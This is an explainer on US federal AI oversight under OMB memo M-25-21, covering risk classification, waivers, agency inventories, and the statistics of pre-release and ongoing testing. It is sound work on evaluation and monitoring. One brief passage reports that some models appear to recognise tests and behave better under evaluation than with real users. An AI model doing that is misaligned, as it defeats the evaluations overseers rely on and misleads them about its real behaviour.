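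The definition applies more clearly to Mobile Fortify, a phone app that immigration officers use to compare faces and fingerprints with government records. An officer on the street may have little to go on besides a match, so it could determine whether they detain someone, even though the officer might call it only a lead. Biometric identification by law enforcement is also one of the presumed categories.

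The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did classify the app as high-impact, but officers began using it in May 2025, before all the safeguards were in place. In January 2026, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was still working on the impact assessment and had no fail-safe or appeals process for the app, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

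DHS reached the opposite conclusion about ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts information from records for deportation officers, reasoning that its outputs "are limited to normalized address data". But an officer may go to someone's home because of that data, and if the address is wrong, the people living there suffer the consequences. The classification should depend on whether officers first confirm the address from another source. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues that the department's reliance on human review rests on a fallacy. Her objection is strongest when the reviewer sees little besides what the AI supplied.

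### Determinations, pilots and waivers

M-25-21 gives agencies three ways to avoid some or all of the minimum practices.

| | Determination | Pilot | Waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agency can skip | All seven practices | All seven, except where they are practicable | One or more named practices |
| Who decides | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer | The chief AI officer | The chief AI officer, who cannot delegate the decision |
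| Grounds | The use does not meet the definition | The programme is limited in scale and duration, and people can opt out where possible | The practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or unacceptably impede critical operations |
| Renewal | None required, though the chief AI officer can revisit it | No fixed time limit | Every year |
| Notice to OMB | On request | None specified | Within 30 days |

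Determining that a use isn't high-impact removes the most safeguards and takes the least work. An official who wants to skip only the independent review needs a waiver, which requires a risk assessment specific to the system and the chief AI officer's personal approval. If the same official determines that the use isn't high-impact, they can skip all seven practices after sending the chief AI officer a written explanation. The two decisions differ in principle, because an official who seeks a waiver accepts that the rules apply. But in a borderline case, the official has an obvious reason to prefer the determination.

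Consistent with that incentive, DHS in January 2026 listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. Waivers are much rarer. Most of the about 20 agency compliance plans covered in FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) described a process for granting waivers, but no agency said it had approved one.

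By April 2026, FedScoop had found a waiver at the Department of Energy, which exempted a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so it didn't need the waiver. Because contractors run both Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, M-25-21 may not have bound the department at either site.

A waiver can be the right decision. If a wildfire is approaching a town, waiting for an independent review of an evacuation tool could lead to more deaths than using the tool unreviewed. Under OPM's model waiver for hiring, the agency names the practice to be waived, explains the harm of applying it, describes the controls that remain, and limits the waiver's scope and duration.

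Wilkinson (2026) reported in October, in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, that DHS's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including its prohibitions on particular uses. A department can't relax OMB's rules by changing its own, so the limits on waiving the seven practices should still apply. But the officer could waive any prohibition that exists only in the directive.

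The pilot exemption is vague in a different way, because OMB sets no maximum number of users or months. In July 2026, ICE moved a tool that captures and analyses licence plates back to pilot status, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The tool had been operational since September 2025. ICE could have made it a genuine pilot by restricting it to one office and setting an end date, but it gave no justification for the change and deleted the information about safeguards from the tool's inventory entry.

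### What happened at the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to implement the practices for their high-impact uses or stop using the AI. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all nine risk fields for 90 deployed uses and moved four others to pre-deployment or retirement |
| Labor | Listed one high-impact use, which removes personal information from records, and said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
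| NASA | Had not finished the independent review or monitoring protocols for its one high-impact use |
| State | Retired one use and gave no information about an appeals process for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact and had not met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Reclassified the two Copilot uses as not high-impact |
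| General Services Administration | Published an inventory that did not classify uses by risk |

The deadline had some effect, since Veterans Affairs took uses out of deployment. But NASA told FedScoop that its high-impact use had proper guardrails, while its own inventory listed the independent review as incomplete. On a plain reading of M-25-21, NASA and the EPA should have stopped using the AI or obtained a waiver for whatever was missing.

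The departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services (HHS), and Homeland Security (DHS) had neither answered FedScoop nor posted an update. DHS published its update in July, with most of the risk fields for its high-impact uses filled in. Anex-Ries asked FedScoop what had been happening with those tools between April and July, when OMB required agencies to discontinue any that didn't comply.

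DHS also reclassified "Answer Engine", an airport screening tool, as high-impact and described its safeguards, but said an appeals process was "not applicable". Within DHS, ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to abscond, and a résumé screening tool it had begun using in January. Customs and Border Protection reclassified a mobile identity tool for travellers as not high-impact, without giving a reason, and deleted the risk information it had published.

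### What a published inventory can show

Veterans Affairs gave 810 answers about its 90 uses, and staff chose 720 of them from menus. Those answers show that someone filled in the boxes, but not whether the reviews were any good.

An agency's admission that a review is unfinished is more informative, because the agency has little reason to invent it. Comparing versions of the inventory also helps. Only the January version let people outside DHS see that the traveller tool once had risk information. That version listed ICE's translation service as pre-deployment, but the July version gave June 2025 as the date it went live, so officers had been using it for about a year before the public inventory showed it.

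Readers of an agency's AI inventory can't find a use that the agency left out. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses, but its inventory omitted a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agency's inspector general examined the pilot and believed it met OMB's definition of high-impact. Managers disagreed, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent.

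The inspector general has the better argument, since OMB lists fraud detection among the uses presumed to be high-impact. The managers might have relied on the pilot exemption, but that requires certification from the chief AI officer, and agencies must list pilots in their inventories anyway. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to improve how it identifies high-impact uses. An inspector general's review is a much stronger check than reading an inventory spreadsheet, because an inspector general can question managers about a tool they never listed.

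The weaknesses date back to at least 2023, when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reported that most agency inventories were incomplete or inaccurate. In 2024 GAO recommended that DHS start checking that its entries are accurate. Even accurate entries may contain little information. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* describes the typical 2025 entry as a single sentence without the context needed to understand the system.

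An AI inventory can also be complete without being useful. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that GAO found the required information in DHS's January inventory, though the entries reveal little about how well immigration enforcement tools perform. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) goes further, arguing that the department has failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

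### Sensible narrowing or avoidance

Agencies classified 445 uses as high-impact in their 2025 inventories, according to Government Executive (2026). High-impact uses make up 59 percent of the inventory at Veterans Affairs, 36 percent at Justice and 23 percent at DHS, but less than 1 percent at HHS, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* Only two of nearly 450 HHS uses had the label, and neither was fully deployed, so the department had no risk fields to complete.

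A low number could reflect sensible narrowing. OMB wants safeguards in proportion to risk, and its footnote on "principal basis" allows agencies to exclude tools that play a minor part in an important process. If staff must write an impact assessment for every email assistant, they will have less time to examine a tool that affects medical care, and they may start treating all assessments as a formality.

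Anex-Ries told FedScoop that HHS and DHS seemed to be using the words "a principal basis" as a workaround, and that HHS's justifications were only two sentences long. Some of the entries support his suspicion. One planned HHS tool would "do the first cut at scoring" essays for health service scholarships, which could easily determine who gets the money, but the department didn't list it even as presumed high-impact.

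Another HHS tool could support either interpretation. Staff receive hundreds of forms a day raising concerns about the safety of children released from the department's care. In 2024, HHS described an AI tool that would recommend which forms to prioritise, and classified it as safety-impacting under the earlier rules. A very similar entry in 2025 mentions only extracting data and checking that forms are complete, and HHS decided that this use wasn't high-impact. If the department removed the ranking function, it narrowed the tool and the new classification may be right. If it only rewrote the description, children could still wait longer because of the AI's recommendation. The software's change history and a day's work queue would show whether the tool still ranks forms.

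When an AI tool advises officials, an agency could plant errors to test how much they rely on it. Measuring how often they agree with the tool isn't enough, because an accurate tool and a careful official will usually agree. Suppose the agency puts 100 deliberately wrong summaries into officials' normal work, with the correct documents attached, and makes sure that no resulting decision takes effect. If the officials correct 90 of them, they are deciding the cases from their own reading. If they correct 15, the summary is a principal basis for their decisions in any ordinary sense, and the agency should restore the high-impact label. OPM's model determination already commits an agency to reconsider if tests or audits show that its human review isn't working as documented, but OPM doesn't require this test.

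The pattern of reclassifications is weaker evidence, but it is easier to collect. If agencies are correcting honest mistakes, they should raise some classifications as well as lower others, and give reasons. If they are avoiding the requirements, they should mainly downgrade tools with unfinished safeguards, especially near a deadline. The licence-plate tool fits the avoidance pattern, because all its safeguard fields were marked "in-progress" before ICE called it a pilot again. The traveller tool is harder to explain, since Customs and Border Protection had already filled in its risk fields and would have saved little work by lowering the classification. The agency could have dispelled most of the suspicion by leaving those fields in place and adding a sentence about why the label had changed.

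## What a single test before release can show

Once an agency classifies a use as high-impact, it must test the AI before deploying it. Most tests of this kind are one-off evaluations, which hold four things fixed:

- the version of the system, including its settings and instructions
- the test set, meaning the cases and the answers that count as correct
- the users, who may be the vendor's engineers or only a script that submits questions
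- the date

A test result describes one version of a tool, run by particular people on particular data. Suppose a vendor's engineers ran version 2.1 of a fraud tool in March on 1,000 honest claims from the previous year, and it wrongly flagged 50. That is useful evidence, but an agency buying the tool needs to know how the version it buys will treat next winter's claims when its own examiners use it.

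### From passing a test to deploying safely

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives three conditions for inferring safety from a test: an adequate sample, cases that represent real use, and good behaviour that extends beyond the particular questions in the test. A decision to deploy also depends on the scoring, the version and the failures that people are prepared to accept. Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

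1. The pass wasn't luck. This can fail if the test is small. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses will pass a 100-question test nine times in ten.
2. The test cases resemble real ones. A tool may do well on typed claims and badly on the handwritten ones that arrive by post.
3. The scoring catches the failures that matter. If graders check only that a summary reads well, they will pass one that contains an invented income figure.
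4. The good behaviour carries over to new cases. It may not if the model saw the answers in training.
5. The agency will run the same system that it tested. The vendor may update the model after release, or the agency may connect it to a different database.
6. The remaining failures are rare and mild enough to accept. A test can estimate how often they happen, but someone still has to decide how many are too many.

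If any of these is false, the system may pass its test and still be unsafe to deploy. Adding more questions of the same kind only helps rule out a lucky pass.

A test score can easily leave out how severe the failures were. Princeton University researchers raised this problem with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement standards. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that a standard accuracy score counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted production database as one failure each. It adds that 90 percent accuracy may be enough for a tool that assists a person, but not for one that acts alone.

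### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and a test consists of n independent trials. The probability that the test finds no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, statisticians usually set this probability at 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three approximates a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, p. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

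Multiplying the bound by the number of uses gives the expected failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does the same with measured failure rates.

| Trials with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at a million uses a day | Failures a year at 100,000 claims a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
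| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | One every ten years |

A system can therefore pass 3,000 trials without failing and still fail 1,000 times in a day of a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the test can't establish that. Those 3,000 trials may well be enough for an agency that handles 100,000 claims a year, if it can find and correct 100 mistakes. They are much less reassuring for a popular chatbot, or for any system whose failures could kill someone.

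The common public test sets are too small to detect rare failures reliably. The largest of the eight that Kaur examined has 2,100 questions. A model that complied with one harmful request in 1,000 would show no failures 59 percent of the time on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 such requests. Some failures are rarer still. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives one in a million as an example of a failure rate that testers would miss if they sampled ten answers to each prompt.

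How much a clean test result should change a reviewer's mind depends on the failure rate they are worried about. Suppose a reviewer thinks a system's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.5 percent of uses. By Kaur's formula, 520 clean trials reduce the probability of the higher rate from 50 percent to about 7 percent. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent, the same result reduces the probability of the higher rate only to 44 percent.

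The reviewer also has to consider how bad each mistake would be. If deploying the worse system would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying the better one, Kaur calculates that the reviewer needs 915 clean trials when the worse rate is 1 percent, 9,204 when it is 0.1 percent and 92,097 when it is 0.01 percent. An agency could do this calculation before paying for a test, and would sometimes find that its planned test could not justify deployment whatever the result.

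The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent, and they often aren't. A tester might write 120 templates and produce 25 variations of each by changing names and dates. If the model handles one variation well, it will probably handle the others well, so the test provides less information than 3,000 independent questions would. A standard correction divides the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variations per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 questions are equivalent to about 880 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1 percent to roughly 0.34 percent.

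Poor scoring also weakens the bound. If graders notice only half of the failures, every rate in the table doubles. Drug trials have the same problem. When a trial reports no adverse effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

Skilled testers can do better than a longer list of questions. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team of attackers succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If that team attacks a system once and fails, the result provides about as much evidence as 4,400 prompts without a failure in a test for a failure rate of 0.1 percent. For the fraud tool, the agency could hire a former fraud investigator to try to get false claims past it. But the agency would first need to know how good the investigator was, perhaps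 by having them attack a version with a known weakness. Even if the investigator submitted 100 claims, they would together count as one trial, because each attempt would build on the last.

### When the test differs from real use

Even with independent trials and perfect scoring, the bound applies only to cases like those in the test. Suppose that 2 percent of real claims are handwritten, that the tool misreads 10 percent of these, and that it never misreads a typed one. Its true failure rate is 0.2 percent, or 2,000 failures in a million uses. If all 3,000 test claims are typed, the tool will pass every one, and the tester will report an upper bound of 0.1 percent, half the true rate. Testing 30,000 typed claims would make the error worse, because the reported bound would fall to 0.01 percent while the true rate stayed the same.

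Kaur measured this kind of gap by comparing AdvBench and a similar test set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. Prompts within the test sets resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The tests were designed to resemble attacks rather than ordinary conversation, so this difference doesn't discredit them, but a clean result on them can't support a claim about ordinary users. Kaur also knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could show how well the tests represent attackers.

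Small differences in wording can matter too. In Princeton University's comment, researchers reported that AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools, often handled technical faults well, such as a service timing out, but could fail when someone rephrased an instruction without changing its meaning. A test written entirely by engineers may therefore miss failures that claimants or caseworkers would trigger on the first day of use.

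Some models also show signs of recognising when they are being tested. If a model behaves better in tests than with real users, passing a test is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. Adding more questions helps little, because the model could be answering all of them well only because it recognises the test.

The best way to get representative test cases is to draw them at random from the agency's own recent work. In M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget encourages agencies to test the AI they buy in real-world conditions, where practicable. For the fraud tool, this test could be the trial on incoming claims in which nobody acts on the flags. It would include claims that are handwritten, have missing pages, or explain the claimant's circumstances in the wrong box.

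### Right once and right every time

Testers often ask each question once and report the share of correct answers. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) studied what this leaves out. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into 136 families of four close variations and asked each of 18 models every question six times.

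The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. A stricter standard required a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in all. By that standard, the same five models averaged 86 percent, from 80.5 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The 86 percent figure is stricter than an ordinary accuracy rate. These models still answer a single question from the set correctly about 97 percent of the time. The stricter figure matters when one mistake ruins a long task, or when two people with identical claims should get the same result.

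Some of the drop is arithmetic. If a model were right 97 percent of the time and its errors were independent, it would give 16 correct answers in a row only 61 percent of the time. The models did better than that because their errors were concentrated in particular questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right.

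These two kinds of error call for different tests. If a model always gets a question wrong, asking once will reveal the error, provided the question is in the test. If it is right five times in six, a single try will usually look like a success, so the tester has to ask again. Testing variations of a question also helps, because among the 12 best models, most of the families with any error had only one troublesome question out of four. A tester who picked one variation at random from such a family would miss the problem three times in four.

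The stricter standard also separated models that looked similar. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try, but by 29.4 points when every answer had to be right. Reasoning effort also made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 5.5 met the stricter standard on 68 percent of families at its highest setting, but only 35 percent at its lowest. An agency that tests a model at the highest setting but runs it at the lowest to save money has effectively not tested the system it is using.

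These results probably exaggerate how often the models fail in everyday work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong while they were writing the test. Individuals working without tools also made mistakes, answering about 91 percent of the original questions in each family correctly. The researchers didn't measure whether the same person would be right every time.

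Buying a more capable model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Princeton University's comment describes a study of 14 models over more than 500 benchmark runs, which found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while overall reliability barely improved. The comment also notes that two systems with the same accuracy can need different safeguards. If a system always fails on the same kind of case, the agency can send those cases to a person, but if it fails on different cases each time, there is no obvious group to send.

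### Testing a model that the agency cannot see

In M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget leaves most of these choices to agencies. It sets no minimum number of test cases, no pass mark and no rule about repeating questions. An agency could try 20 claims, once each, and say it had tested the tool.

Many agencies buy their AI and can't examine the code, the model or the training data. They can still test it by querying the service or by giving the vendor test cases to run.

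Querying is the better of the two for most purposes. An agency can count wrong answers without knowing how the model produced them, so the rule of three still applies. It can also change one detail at a time. To find out whether the fraud tool penalises people who move house often, testers could submit the same claim twice, once with one recent address and once with four, and compare the scores. Queries won't reveal what data the vendor used to train the model, and the vendor might replace the model during the test. Testers should therefore record the version, settings and date of every query, and ask the vendor to keep the version fixed until they finish.

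The agency has to trust the vendor more if the vendor runs the test. The vendor could run it several times and send back the best result, or adjust the tool to suit the agency's cases. The agency can reduce the risk by keeping the correct answers to itself, asking for the raw output on every case and doing the scoring. But once the vendor has the cases, the agency can't safely use them to test the next version.

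If a model has already learned from a test's questions, a high score no longer shows that it can do the task. This problem is known as contamination. OMB explains in a footnote that a model trained on test data can pick up spurious patterns that make it look accurate in tests but perform worse in real use. It encourages agencies, where practicable, to ensure that vendors aren't training directly on the test data. It also says contracts should stop vendors from using agency data to improve their commercial products without express permission.

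These are procurement recommendations and aren't among the seven minimum practices. The check for contamination should be compulsory for high-impact uses, because contamination can inflate every other test result.

An agency that can't inspect the training data can still look for signs of contamination. It could randomly split 1,000 recent claims in half, give one half to the vendor for testing and keep the other secret. When the next version arrives, the agency would test it on both halves. If the tool gets 96 percent right on the claims the vendor has seen and 84 percent on the secret ones, the gap is very unlikely to come from chance or a difference in difficulty, because the split was random. The vendor has probably trained or adjusted the tool on the first half, whether or not it meant to.

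Testers usually reduce this risk by keeping questions or answers private, as *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends. The paper comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 questions. NIST has also started a voluntary programme, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, that tests models on unseen data in an isolated environment. Its first tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so an agency buying a fraud tool would still need its own secret test cases.

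### Why test once at all

A test before release can find a problem before it hurts anyone. Testers can run 1,000 honest claims through the fraud tool without putting anyone's rent at risk. They can also create situations that would be dangerous to wait for in real use, such as a medical tool receiving the wrong patient's scan.

Fixed conditions also make it possible to compare tools. If two agencies use different fraud tools on different claimants, a lower error rate at one may only mean that its claims are simpler. Giving both tools the same cases rules out that explanation, and keeping the cases lets someone else repeat the test. The test still needs enough cases to detect a difference in error rates. A few hundred honest claims per tool would usually be enough to distinguish 5 percent from 1 percent, but Kaur calculates that distinguishing 1 percent from half a percent takes about 3,700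 cases per tool.

These tests can also be cheap. When NIST introduced its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it said that automated tests can't serve every purpose but are particularly useful where time, expertise or money is short. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using them as a baseline or a screening tool alongside periodic human review. It also warns that automation can lead testers to favour whatever a machine can easily score, and advises checking a sample of the automated scores against human judgement.

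A single test works best for detecting common failures. If a tool handles about 300 representative cases without a failure, its failure rate is unlikely to be above 1 percent, and many unsuitable tools fail far more often than that. A bad result can be conclusive with even fewer cases than a good one. Suppose a vendor says its tool wrongly flags 1 percent of honest claims, but an agency tests it on 300 of its own honest claims and gets 15 wrongful flags. If the vendor's figure were right for that agency, a result this bad would occur less than once in 100,000 tests, so the agency can reject the tool after a few days' work.

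It is more likely to do so if it has already written down which result would stop the purchase. Kaur recommends setting the decision criteria in advance, because people who have spent months on a project can usually find a reason to accept 15 wrongful flags.

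## How ongoing testing works after release

A fraud tool that passed its test in March can start making more mistakes in June even if nobody has changed it. Suppose the agency redesigns its claim form, and many applicants enter their household's income where the tool is designed to use only their own. Their entries no longer match tax records, so the tool flags more people. The share of honest claims it wrongly flags rises from 5 to 7 percent, or from 4,950 people a year to 6,930.

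Agencies use ongoing testing to catch changes like this. In M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires monitoring that can detect "unforeseen circumstances", changes to the system after deployment, and changes to its data or context of use. OMB doesn't specify a method, and there is no agreed one. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the federal standards agency, NIST, drew on three workshops and 87 papers and found a lack of trusted guidelines for monitoring. NIST published the report in March 2026, weeks before agencies had to have their monitoring in place.

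Ongoing testing takes four main forms:

| Form | For the fraud tool | Changes it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retest | Run a stored set of claims every month | Changes in the tool itself | New kinds of claim, and faults that come and go between tests |
| Retest after a significant modification | Test before adopting a new version or claim form | Harm from a change the agency knows about | Changes that nobody reported or thought important |
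| Sampling of live use | Check a random sample of each week's claims | Shifts in the claims, the applicants or the examiners' habits | Rare failures, and errors whose true outcome never comes to light |
| Investigation of complaints and incidents | Trace each successful appeal back to the tool's output | Failures that nobody thought to measure | Errors that people don't notice or report |

### Why repeating the same test is not enough

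The simplest plan, rerunning the pre-release test every month, would miss the extra errors in this example. The test would give 5 percent in June, July and August because the stored claims are all on the old form, even while the tool was wrongly flagging nearly 2,000 more people a year.

A fixed test is still useful for finding the cause of a problem. If the tool's test score and live results both get worse, the tool has probably changed, and restoring the previous version may help. If only the live results get worse, the claims or the people using the tool have probably changed, and the previous version would make the same mistakes. An agency could keep half its test set fixed and replace the other half with recent claims each time.

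The agency could also submit the same 200 claims every night. If the tool normally gives identical scores to identical claims, any difference means something in the tool has changed. A language model's answers can vary from one try to the next, so the agency would have to repeat each question and compare the averages.

The nightly check is the best answer to the objection that vendors change their models without notice. Rao and colleagues report that participants in NIST's workshops said it was difficult to keep up with vendors' rapid releases. A contract can require a vendor to announce changes, but the nightly check can also catch some changes the vendor made by accident.

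### Deciding which changes need a retest

OMB defines a significant modification as an update to an AI application, or to the conditions in which an agency uses it, that "meaningfully alters" its impact and makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. The new claim form would qualify, although it isn't part of the tool. But the definition is hard to apply, because an agency often can't know how much a change matters before testing it.

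The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-24-10 required each human review after a significant modification to include new tests in real-world conditions and to involve an internal authority that neither developed nor operated the system. It also told agencies to introduce new features gradually where possible, to allow time to notice problems. Under M-25-21, agencies choose the tests themselves, and its monitoring practice doesn't mention gradual release.

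Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three small changes in March and April 2026 that caused problems in the company's coding tool. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the instruction. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, and removed the instruction after one showed a 3 percent drop.

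The first two changes were introduced and undone without a new model release, so a customer who retested only when the model's name changed would have missed them. The instruction was introduced alongside a new model, Opus 4.7, so a customer who retested then could have attributed the instruction's effect to the model. The bug also got past code reviews and automated tests. It affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a test that starts a fresh session each time would never trigger it.

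An agency should therefore list in advance the changes that will trigger a retest, instead of debating whether each change is significant. Besides a new model version or claim form, the fraud tool's list might include any change to its settings or data sources, a new group of claimants, and any new consequence of a flag. Most of these would need only a short retest, followed by a full one if the results differ.

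### Sampling live claims

Suppose the agency takes a random sample of 1,000 honest claims each week and counts how many the tool flagged. The result will vary by chance, so an alarm set at exactly 5 percent would go off in nearly half of all weeks even if nothing had changed. The standard error measures this variation:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the true rate of wrongful flags and n is the number of honest claims in the sample. With p at 0.05 and n at 1,000, the standard error is 0.69 percentage points. An alarm set two standard errors above 5 percent has a threshold of 6.38 percent, so it goes off at 64 or more wrongful flags in the sample.

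If the true rate rises to 7 percent, the weekly results will vary around 7 percent with a standard error of 0.81 points. The alarm line is 0.62 points, or 0.77 standard errors, below 7 percent, so about 78 percent of results will fall above it if they follow a normal distribution. The agency therefore has about a 78 percent chance of catching the rise in any one week, and about a 95 percent chance within two weeks.

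A sample of 200 works much less well. Its standard error at the old rate is 1.54 points, which puts the alarm line at 8.08 percent, above the new true rate. The alarm therefore goes off only when the sample contains unusually many wrongful flags, and the chance of that is about 27 percent each week. On average, the agency waits nearly four weeks for the alarm, compared with just over one week with the larger sample. The tool wrongly flags about 38 more people a week than it did at the old rate, so the longer wait adds about 90 of these extra wrongful flags.

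| Honest claims sampled each week | Alarm line | Chance of catching the rise each week | False alarms if nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.1% (two standard errors) | 27% | One or two a year |
| 1,000 | 6.4% (two standard errors) | 78% | One or two a year |
| 1,000 | 7.1% (three standard errors) | 47% | About one a decade |

One or two false alarms a year are acceptable for a single measure, but an agency might also track the rate by region, age, type of claim and so on. If it tracked 20 independent measures with the same two-standard-error rule, it would get at least one false alarm in more than a third of weeks, and staff would soon ignore them. It could use the stricter line for the less important measures. An agency that can only manage 200 claims a week could combine four weeks into one sample of 800, which would give it a 69 percent chance of catching the rise.

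For a sample with 1,000 honest claims, the agency needs to check only the 59 or so flagged claims. At two hours each, that takes about 118 hours, compared with 2,000 hours to check all 1,000 honest claims. The agency can count every unflagged claim as honest with very little error, because only about one in 1,000 is fraudulent. An agency with enough examiners checks every flagged claim anyway. Three examiners have only about 104 hours a week in total, so they would probably have to use the smaller sample, which takes about 24 hours.

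### When the true outcome arrives late or never

These calculations assume that examiners check the week's flags promptly. If they work through a fourteen-month queue in order of arrival, a problem that begins in June won't appear in their results until the following August. The agency can fix this by moving a random sample of new flags to the front of the queue.

It can also watch the total number of flags, which it knows immediately. In the example, flags rise from 5.85 to 7.83 percent of all claims. An alarm based on the whole week's claims, again set two standard errors above normal, would have about a 93 percent chance of catching this rise without any examiner opening a file. But the total would rise by the same amount if the true share of fraudulent claims went from 1 percent to about 3.3 percent, so it can't show whether the extra flags are wrong. The alarm is therefore a good reason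 to check a larger sample, but not to switch off the tool.

Testers never learn whether some claims were fraudulent. If fraudsters learn how to avoid the tool and its catch rate falls from 90 to 60 percent, the number of frauds in 1,000 unflagged claims rises only from about one to about four. Examiners would need 2,000 hours to check those claims, and the count would be too small to show much about the catch rate. It takes less work to submit invented claims based on recently discovered schemes and count how many the tool flags. This test can't show whether the tool misses schemes that nobody has discovered.

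An average can also hide a change. In the earlier example, the tool wrongly flagged 13 percent of honest claimants who had moved house often and 3 percent of everyone else. If those rates changed to 21 percent and 1 percent, the overall rate would still be 5 percent and the alarm would not go off. To catch this, the agency has to measure the groups separately.

That requires more information about claimants, and one objection is that monitoring intrudes on privacy. This is a fairly weak objection when examiners sample claim files that the agency already holds for the same purpose. It is much stronger for a chatbot or therapy app, whose logs may contain things people would never tell an official. Rao and colleagues cite work describing a trade-off between privacy and detail, and note that even timestamps in an incident report could help someone identify a user.

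Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that data protection law prevented Amsterdam from giving individual records to journalists examining its welfare fraud model. Instead, the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them on its own data and returned only totals. This let outsiders compare results for men and women without seeing anyone's file, but it took a lot of time and the journalists had to trust the city's figures.

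### Learning from complaints

User complaints can reveal problems that no one had thought to test for. In August 2025, users began reporting worse answers from Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three infrastructure bugs, one of which sent requests to the wrong servers. That bug affected about 0.8 percent of requests to one model at first, and 16 percent during the worst hour.

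Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Averages also make it hard to detect a fault that affects few requests. Misrouting 0.8 percent of requests would have lowered the overall success rate by only 0.16 percentage points if those requests had been 20 points less likely to succeed. Privacy controls made the investigation harder by limiting engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs. Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems but would still need reports from users.

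At a benefits agency, the content of appeals is likely to be more useful than their number. If examiners wrongly refuse a tenth of the honest claims that the tool flags, and a fifth of those claimants appeal, the rise to 7 percent would increase well-founded appeals from about two a week to just under three, which is too small a change to notice in the total. But if several people wrote that they had entered their household's income because the new form seemed to ask for it, a caseworker could find the cause in an afternoon.

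Appeals staff can make that connection only if the file shows that the tool flagged the claim, since claimants may not know that an AI system was involved. Sometimes the evidence has to come from outside the agency. Sweden's social insurance agency stopped using a fraud model after journalists and the data protection authority investigated it, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*.

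### The Epic sepsis model

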